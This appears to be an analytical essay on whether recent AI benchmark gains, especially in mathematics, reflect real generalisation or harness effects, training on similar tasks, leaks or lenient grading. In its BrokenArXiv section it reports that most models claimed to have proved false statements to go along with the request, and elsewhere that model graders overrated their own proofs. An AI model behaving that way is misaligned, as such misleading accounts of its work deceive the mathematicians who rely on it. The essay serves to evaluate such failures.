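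Some of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 came from changes in the software that connects a model to the games. The official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, and the model scored 7.8%. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reported a much higher score after it let the model keep its reasoning and summarise older material. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without such settings makes comparisons fair. EconoTimes (2026) reports that the later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's own software. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2's score of 100% also depended on an adapter.

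The setup can't account for all of the improvement, because OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% with the standard software alone. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that Astra generally needed fewer actions than people on the levels it completed, so it wasn't completing them by trying every option.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between 2 and 10 members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-2 task, and at least two of them solved it. This shows that people can solve the tasks without training, but not that most people find them easy. A task that eight out of ten people failed would still meet this standard, so a typical person might not score 100%.

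### Transfer or hidden similarity?

When a model improves on a task that nobody seems to have trained it on, it may have learned to reason in ways that transfer to new tasks, or the task may resemble something in the training data that outsiders don't know about. For example, looking ahead and checking the opponent's replies still help in a secret board game, and a developer may have trained its model on hundreds of other board games.

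If hidden similarity is the main cause, scores should rise most on tests with a public, popular format and least on tests that combine rules in unusual ways. If reasoning transfers, scores should rise on both kinds of test.

Claude Opus 5 provided a partial test in July 2026, when it scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, nearly four times the previous record. ARC Prize attributed the gain to better reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this result with the model's performance on Witness, a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning. Its gain on Witness was much smaller, and its score of 43.4 was statistically tied with those of two other models. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

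Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games. Opus 5 was the first of these models developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, so Anthropic could have made practice games in the same style. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that a bad result on one game could be an isolated setback, because Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. The larger rise on the public format suggests that practice helped, but one unusual game is far too few to show that the model's reasoning failed to transfer.

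The best evidence for transfer comes from tasks that developers have little reason to train on. Epoch AI mentions MirrorCode, in which models rebuild large software packages from scratch. The models do nearly as well in programming languages with little training material as in common ones. This shows that programming skill carries over between languages, which is a smaller step than learning a new domain. Epoch AI leaves open how far the transfer extends, especially to work that is harder to check automatically.

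Both explanations can also be true. A model that practises on a thousand kinds of game may pick up habits that work in a new kind, such as testing a rule before relying on it. Training on many similar tasks would then have produced the transfer. Users mostly need to know whether the model can handle their own unusual tasks, and the best evidence is its results on many unusual tasks chosen without regard to what developers train on.

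### Learning during the test

A tester can also measure how much a model improves over repeated attempts at an unfamiliar task. A high first score may come from training on similar tasks, but improvement across attempts shows that the model is learning from the task.

EBR-bench, built by Epoch AI, does this with Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. A model plays the opening part of the game repeatedly, keeps notes, and can complete up to 21 objectives each time. When the test came out in July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported almost no improvement, even over 30 games. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 kept taking about 2.1 units of "fatigue" (the game's version of damage) per round, compared with 3.5 for random play and about 0.6 for an expert. A strategy guide helped the models complete only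 2 to 3.5 more objectives. Epoch AI concluded that AI systems were still fairly limited by what they had been trained on.

That finding is out of date. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that leading models since GPT-6 Astra have scored above the median human on average and have occasionally matched the best human. Of the 15 people Epoch AI recruited, 13 finished, and the best human score so far is 21 out of 21. Astra's first results relied on a card that lets a player avoid much of the game's planning. Epoch AI banned the card because the test was meant to measure broader learning, even though the best human player had used it too.

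Epoch AI calculates a learning score by taking the better of the last two games in each run and comparing runs of ten games with separate runs of two. In July, these scores were around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives in the longer runs than in the shorter ones in one experiment, and other leading models completed two or three more. These results come from a few runs of one game, but a gain of five objectives out of 21 is large. Prior knowledge of the game can't easily explain it, because that would have helped in the short runs too.

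Developers can also train models to take better notes and learn from them. So a rising learning score shows that a model can now learn something new about this game, but not that it learns well without relevant training.

### Why scores on different tests rise together

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, which makes it possible to combine many tests into a single index. Epoch AI suggests that developers may work on each domain separately and make sure that every new model improves in all of them, or that a general ability may affect all the scores. Which explanation is right matters for new kinds of problem, because separate work on each domain wouldn't help in a domain that no developer had worked on.

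Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, provide some evidence for a general ability. They compared the scores of 61 models on 24 tests with and without first training each model on practice material for the test. Two tests ranked a typical pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time without practice and about 88% with it. A single underlying factor accounted for 70% of the variation in scores without practice and 86% with it.

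Scores on different tests correlated more strongly once the models had equal practice. They should have correlated less if unequal practice were the main reason scores rise together. So for these models, differences in practice had mostly been obscuring a common factor, which is closely related to how much computing power went into pretraining.

But all 61 models have 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest has 200 times as many as the smallest. With such a wide range of sizes, the larger models are likely to score higher on almost any test. Leading commercial models are closer in size and have had much more training on specific tasks, so separate work on each domain could matter more for them. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on most of these models because the developers don't let them train the models freely.

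Another way to check is to use secret and obscure tasks. If a general ability drives the scores, a model should do about as well on an undisclosed game as its other results predict. If developers improve each domain separately, results on the game should fall behind over time. A single game could still be misleading, because it may happen to suit some models better than others.

### How to test for generalisation

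Most of the tests above change familiarity and difficulty together. To measure the effect of familiarity, a tester needs to keep difficulty the same, which takes more planning than writing new questions. With a board game, the steps could be as follows.

1. Choose a game that models have certainly practised, such as chess, as the control. If a model fails there too, the problem may be poor planning or trouble reading the board, and its failure on new rules says little.
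2. Change one thing at a time, starting with the positions, then the notation, then the rules. Keep the answer format, software and token budget the same throughout.
3. Use a game-playing program to match the difficulty of the positions. Useful measures include the number of legal moves, how far ahead a player must look, and how much worse the second-best move is.
4. Recruit people who have never played the game. Teach half of them the ordinary rules and half the changed ones, so that both groups are equally inexperienced and any difference in their scores comes from difficulty.
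5. Use many different rule changes as well as many positions.
6. Give the models a few solved examples with the changed rules, then test them again on other positions.

Suppose people solve 80% of the ordinary puzzles and 70% of the changed ones, while a model solves 90% and 60%. In logits, the people's score fell by 0.54 and the model's by 1.79. If the model's score had also fallen by only 0.54, it would have solved about 84% of the changed puzzles. The 24-point gap between that and its actual 60% is probably due to the unfamiliar rules, unless the changes are harder for models for some other reason.

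The human comparison needs more people than testers usually recruit. For *Chess Puzzles*, Epoch AI had five players answer 20 puzzles each. The two best players each got 75% right, but with so few puzzles, their true accuracy could be from about 53% to 89%. Detecting a real fall from 80% to 70% between two groups takes about 290 answers from each group. In practice it takes more, because answers from the same person tend to be alike.

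The solved examples in the last step help explain a fall in the model's score. If ten examples bring the model from 60% to 80%, unfamiliarity was probably most of the problem. If they make no difference, the changed rules may require something the model can't do, or the examples may have been the wrong ones. *GDPevo* (2026), a test of whether AI agents learn from practice on business tasks, describes the same difficulty. If the practice tasks show the exact procedure, an agent may improve just by copying it. If they teach nothing relevant, a lack of improvement means little. *GDPevo* therefore spreads the rules over five practice tasks, combines them differently in five test tasks, and specifies in advance what should carry over.

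The tester should also record which models finished training before the rule changes became public, since later ones may have practised on them.

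## Judging a claimed gain: mathematics from 2025 to 2026

In the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), the country's best high-school students write full proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 contest, while the best model released before the 2025 contest scored just under 5% on that year's problems. In the year to May 2026, the best average across all of MathArena's tests rose from 45% to 84%, although part of the 45% is a statistical estimate. GPT-5.5 also answered 74% of the questions MathArena's team had drawn from new research papers.

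The 5% depends on which models count as released before the problems were public. In *Proof or Bluff?*, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 each averaged 2 marks out of 42 on the 2025 exam, or 4.8%. But the study also counts Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models available beforehand, and it averaged 10.3 marks, or 25%. The gain is therefore 93 or 74 percentage points, and the smaller figure is safer to use.

Each olympiad has only six problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 10 of its 10.3 marks on problems 1 and 4, the two easiest, and averaged about 1% on the other four. Miller's formula for repeated attempts gives a margin of error of about plus or minus 28 percentage points for a model that averages 50% over four attempts at six problems. MathArena's team therefore uses contests this small to track overall progress, not to rank models. A gap of 74 points is still much too large to be due to chance, and other proof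 contests show a similar rise.

| Contest | Best score | System | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO, March 2025 | 5% or 25% | DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3, or Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human experts |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), July 2025 | Just under 40% | Best of the models MathArena tested | Human experts |
| Putnam, December 2025 | 86% | DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale with added software | The contest's own graders |
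| USAMO, March 2026 | 98% | GPT-5.5 | Three models, then people |
| IMO, July 2026 | All six problems solved | Claude Fable 5 | Models, then three former medallists |

The 2025 IMO figure comes from Balunovic and colleagues, and the 2026 figure comes from *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026). A special version of Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO, so the table understates what the best systems could do that year.

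### Leaked problems or an easier paper

GPT-5.5's system card dates from April 2026, a month after the olympiad, so the model could have seen the problems in training. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which scored 74%, gives cleaner evidence because Google published its model card in February, before the contest. Leaked problems therefore can't explain the rise from 25% to 74% between these two Gemini models, though they might have helped GPT-5.5 with some of the rest of the gain. The IMO result supports the same conclusion, because the 2026 problems appeared after the training cutoff of every model in the AutoFyn test.

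It is harder to rule out that the 2026 exam was easier. The published tables for the two USAMOs have no model in common, so we can't directly compare one model's scores on both. Running an old model on the new exam would help a lot. DeepSeek-R1's weights are public, and four attempts at all six problems cost about $2 in 2025, though someone would also have to mark the 24 proofs.

The IMO offers indirect evidence about whether easier papers explain the gains. About one contestant in twelve wins a gold medal, so the score needed for gold falls when the paper is harder. It fell from 35 out of 42 in 2025 to 29 in 2026. The American team came second in 2026, yet according to the IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026), its six members earned only 67% of the marks on problems 2, 3 and 6. The 2026 IMO was therefore probably harder for people, and the best model still went from scoring under 40% to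 solving every problem. Unless the IMO became much easier for models while becoming harder for people, easier papers can't explain the gains in general, although the 2026 USAMO may have been easier than the 2025 one.

### More thinking time

Higher spending on each problem is unlikely to be the main reason newer models score higher. In 2025, 24 answers from o1-pro cost $228, or about $9.50 each, but averaged only 3%. GPT-5.5 cost an average of $1.26 per problem across MathArena's tests. Prices differ between models, so cost is only a rough measure of how much thinking a model does.

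Extra effort does help once a model is strong enough to use it. For *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), 49 mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions with known answers. Five models tried each question once and left 41 unsolved. Three of those models then made 20 attempts each, which reduced the number to 16. After three more attempts by two models that think for much longer, only 2 remained. A question counted as solved if any attempt by any model succeeded. A mathematician without the answer key would have to find the right answer among as many as 60 attempts.

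MathArena averages its olympiad scores over four attempts, so it can't have inflated them by picking the best one. Other results depend more on the harness, which is software that calls a model repeatedly and checks its work. GLM 5.2 scored 20.7 out of 42 on the 2026 IMO with its developer's software and 32.0 with AutoFyn. The first score is well below the gold-medal score and the second is above it, at least by AutoFyn's unofficial marking.

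### Lenient grading

The graders changed between the two USAMOs, from human experts to language models whose marks people reviewed. Model graders can give much higher marks than people do. In the 2025 study, o3-mini gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 marks, compared with 0.9 from the human graders.

But leniency on this scale would not produce a score of 98%. The study tried three models as graders, and the highest mark any of them gave was 57%. The 2026 graders also gave Claude Opus 4.6 only 47%, so they weren't accepting every solution. The Putnam organisers also marked the AI solutions themselves, using the same rubrics as for students. Official IMO graders gave 30 marks out of 42 to a system described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), one more than it needed for gold. Lenient grading could account for a few points of the USAMO gain, but probably not much more.

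### Practice at writing proofs

Developers had trained the models of early 2025 largely on problems with a short final answer that a program could check, and the 2025 graders saw the effects in the proofs. Models ended solutions with a boxed answer even when the problem didn't need one. On one problem, QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers met the conditions, then gave only 2 as its final answer. Models also treated patterns in small cases as proof and skipped essential steps by calling them trivial. These habits do little harm when only the final answer is graded, but they lose most of the marks for a proof.

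Earlier models may already have had some of the ability to solve these problems. In an essay on the 2025 IMO, Epoch AI recalls that o3-mini seemed to have much of what it needed to solve many of the 2025 USAMO problems, although it scored only 2%. If so, a modest amount of training in writing proofs could have raised scores a lot.

Developers have since begun to train models for this task. *QED-Nano* (2026) describes a small model trained to prove hard theorems, with another language model marking its attempts. The researchers chose this grader using 438 solutions that people had marked for MathArena. The system that scored 30 marks at the IMO also had special training in olympiad mathematics. It got full marks on four problems and one mark on each of the other two.

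OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.5 in a similar way. Practice at writing proofs is probably the main reason USAMO scores rose so steeply. The gain is just as useful to someone who wants an olympiad proof, but this means the 74-point rise overstates the improvement in solving mathematics problems generally.

### Broader ability

Tests that don't ask for proofs can show whether models improved at anything besides writing proofs. FrontierMath's hardest problems have answers that a program can check. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on that tier, GPT-5.5 about 75% and Claude Fable 5 88%. Practice at writing proofs can't directly explain this rise. However, the 88% comes from a revised version of the tier, so the comparison is exact only if the older model's score does too.

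Scores on new research questions also rose, though the evidence is weaker. GPT-5.5 scored 74% on 103 questions drawn from papers posted between January and April 2026. Anthropic reported a score of 91% for Claude Mythos 5.1 on 49 questions from June. The June questions may have been easier, and each model may have seen some of the papers it was tested on.

Short-answer contests no longer help separate the best models. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 100% on the 2026 AIME in early June. The model also led GPT-5.5 by one point on Apex, MathArena's set of problems that earlier models had failed, but that lead means almost nothing because Apex has only 12 problems.

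### Where the same models did badly

MathArena's May 2026 results show that a model can be strong on olympiad proofs but much weaker on related tasks. This is evidence against the idea that one general ability lay behind all these gains.

| Model | USAMO 2026 | Research questions (ArXivMath) | Not "proving" false statements (BrokenArXiv) | Formal proofs (ArXivLean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 74.1% | 71.7% | 17.1% |
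| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 67.0% | 37.7% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74.4% | 66.4% | 16.2% | 14.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 60.7% | 59.8% | 14.2% | not tested |
| Kimi K2.6 | 51.2% | 56.2% | 13.7% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 58.0% | 4.5% | not tested |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 44.6% | 45.0% | 9.2% | 0.0% |

On BrokenArXiv, a model asked to prove a false statement gets full credit for pointing out the error or admitting that it has no proof, and half credit for proving a corrected version without mentioning the change. Most models usually claimed to have proved the false statement. GPT-5.4 wrote nearly perfect olympiad proofs, but a mathematician who relied on it would still have had to check whether each statement it claimed to prove was true.

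Much of this failure comes from going along with the request. On the March 2026 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 13.8% when the testers asked it to prove false statements. When they asked whether the statements were true or false, it correctly rejected 60.7% of the false ones. But it also rejected nearly a fifth of the true ones, so it often couldn't tell true from false. Asking it to criticise and revise its proofs raised its score from 13.8% to only 34.8%. The score stayed low mostly because models tried to repair a flawed proof of a false statement instead of giving up on it.

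Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) point out in *Euston* that all of BrokenArXiv's statements are false, so a model that always refused would get a perfect score. They trained a small model on matched pairs of true and false statements. When the prompt allowed the model to disprove a statement, its score on BrokenArXiv problems rose from 40% to 87%. But on a balanced set of true and false statements, it rejected 52% of the true ones, up from 39%. Most of the 47-point gain could therefore have come from saying "false" more often.

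GPT-5.5 clearly doesn't refuse everything, since it wrote nearly perfect olympiad proofs. But the 72% would be easier to interpret if we also knew how often it refuses to prove true research statements.

ArXivLean requires proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. GPT-5.5 solved 7 of 41 problems (17%), and its true rate on similar problems could be from about 9% to 31%. Each attempt was limited to 200 tool calls, although some proofs might take thousands of lines of code.

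This figure is a poor guide to what models can do with more time. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic released in September 2026. Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, but putting it into Lean is a huge task. A current model might still do badly on ArXivLean under the limit of 200 tool calls, and only rerunning the test would settle this. The BrokenArXiv scores also predate the strongest models of late 2026.

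### Solved but unpublished problems

Contest problems and questions from papers have published answers, so a tester has to check when they were published and whether near-copies appeared earlier. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses research problems that its contributors have solved but not published. The proofs can't be in a model's training data unless someone has leaked them, and the organisers can still compare a model's proof with a human one.

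The first batch of ten problems, in February 2026, was an informal experiment. Anyone could try them for a week before the solutions came out. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers found some of the submitted proofs nearly impossible to check, and in some cases they couldn't tell how much of the work humans had done.

The organisers of the second batch therefore ran four AI systems themselves, giving them no human help, and about 30 experts marked the anonymous solutions. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the ten problems had at least one solution that was correct or needed only minor revisions. One system solved a problem in probability with an approach that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees. No system made real progress on a problem in metric geometry.

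An unpublished proof can still use a familiar method. Three systems solved a problem in discrete geometry by adapting a proof that the problem's author had already published for a similar problem. Several solutions copied that paper's labels and phrasing without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues found that systems tended to do best when a problem resembled results in the literature. First Proof therefore tests whether a model can solve new research problems, some of which are similar to published ones.

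The third batch, in October, had five systems. First Proof (2026) reports that at least one system solved each of the ten problems. Referees scored each solution for correctness from −1 to 1, so a wrong proof could cost marks, while a system that declined a problem got zero. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the number of solutions that scored at least 0.5, the pass mark:

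| System | Main model or models | Passed, of 10 | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 9 | On |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | On |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | On |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | Off |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | Off |

Siege declined five problems, so it solved three of the five it attempted. Someone who has to check every proof could find it more useful than a system that also solved three but attempted every problem. MerLean used GPT-6 Astra but solved fewer problems than Astra did alone, so a harness doesn't always help. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra, but its run cost $1,888 and Astra's cost $36.

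With only ten problems, the difference between nine and seven could easily be due to chance. Seven against none is strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra did better than Humanize, though web search may have helped GPT-6 Astra. It couldn't have found the unpublished proofs by searching, but it could have found related results.

ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. That is weak evidence of progress because the problems were different. The June organisers had also kept only problems that several leading models had failed in a preliminary test. One of those models was a less powerful version of GPT-5.5, so this selection probably lowered the score of GPT-5.5 Pro, the OpenAI system in the June benchmark.

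Correct proofs can also be hard to use, which a single score for correctness would not measure. The referees judged that only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions cited earlier work adequately, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for clarity of writing.

### Open problems

When a model solves a problem that nobody has solved before, it can't have copied the solution from its training data. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced that an internal model had produced a broad range of new results on open problems. Palazzolo's *How OpenAI Beat Math* counted 722 papers in the release. OpenAI also shared proofs in Lean.

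Solving an open problem establishes more than any contest score could. An olympiad problem has a solution that a good student can find in a few hours, and a model may have practised on thousands like it. On an open problem, a model may have learned every method it uses from earlier papers, but it still has to find a combination that works. If the proof is written in Lean, a computer can check it, which also removes most of the doubt about lenient grading.

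A solution alone doesn't show how much of the work the model did. A person may have chosen the problem, suggested the approach or corrected mistakes. Outsiders need the full record of prompts and replies to judge this.

Even a large collection of successes doesn't show how often a system fails. If each of the 722 papers solved one problem and the model had tried 1,000 problems, its success rate would be 72%. If it had tried 100,000, the rate would be 0.7%. Both rates would be impressive for open problems, but a mathematician deciding whether to spend a month's budget on one problem needs to know which is closer to the true rate.

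The papers also can't show which model is best, because other models may not have tried the same problems. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems is closer to an ordinary test. It contains unsolved problems for which a program can check proposed solutions, so several models can attempt the same problems and nobody needs to know the answers in advance. Automatic checking favours problems that ask for an object with certain properties over those that need a long proof. The collection also can't stay fixed for long, because later models may have seen published solutions.

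Random sampling makes it possible to estimate the missing failure rate. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on conjectures chosen at random from recent papers and counts failures as well as successes. If a model proved or disproved 12 of 200 such conjectures, its success rate would be 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 10%. For the rate to measure the model alone, the testers would also have to fix the budget in advance and let nobody help the model. They could then draw a new sample for each generation of models and test the older models on it too.
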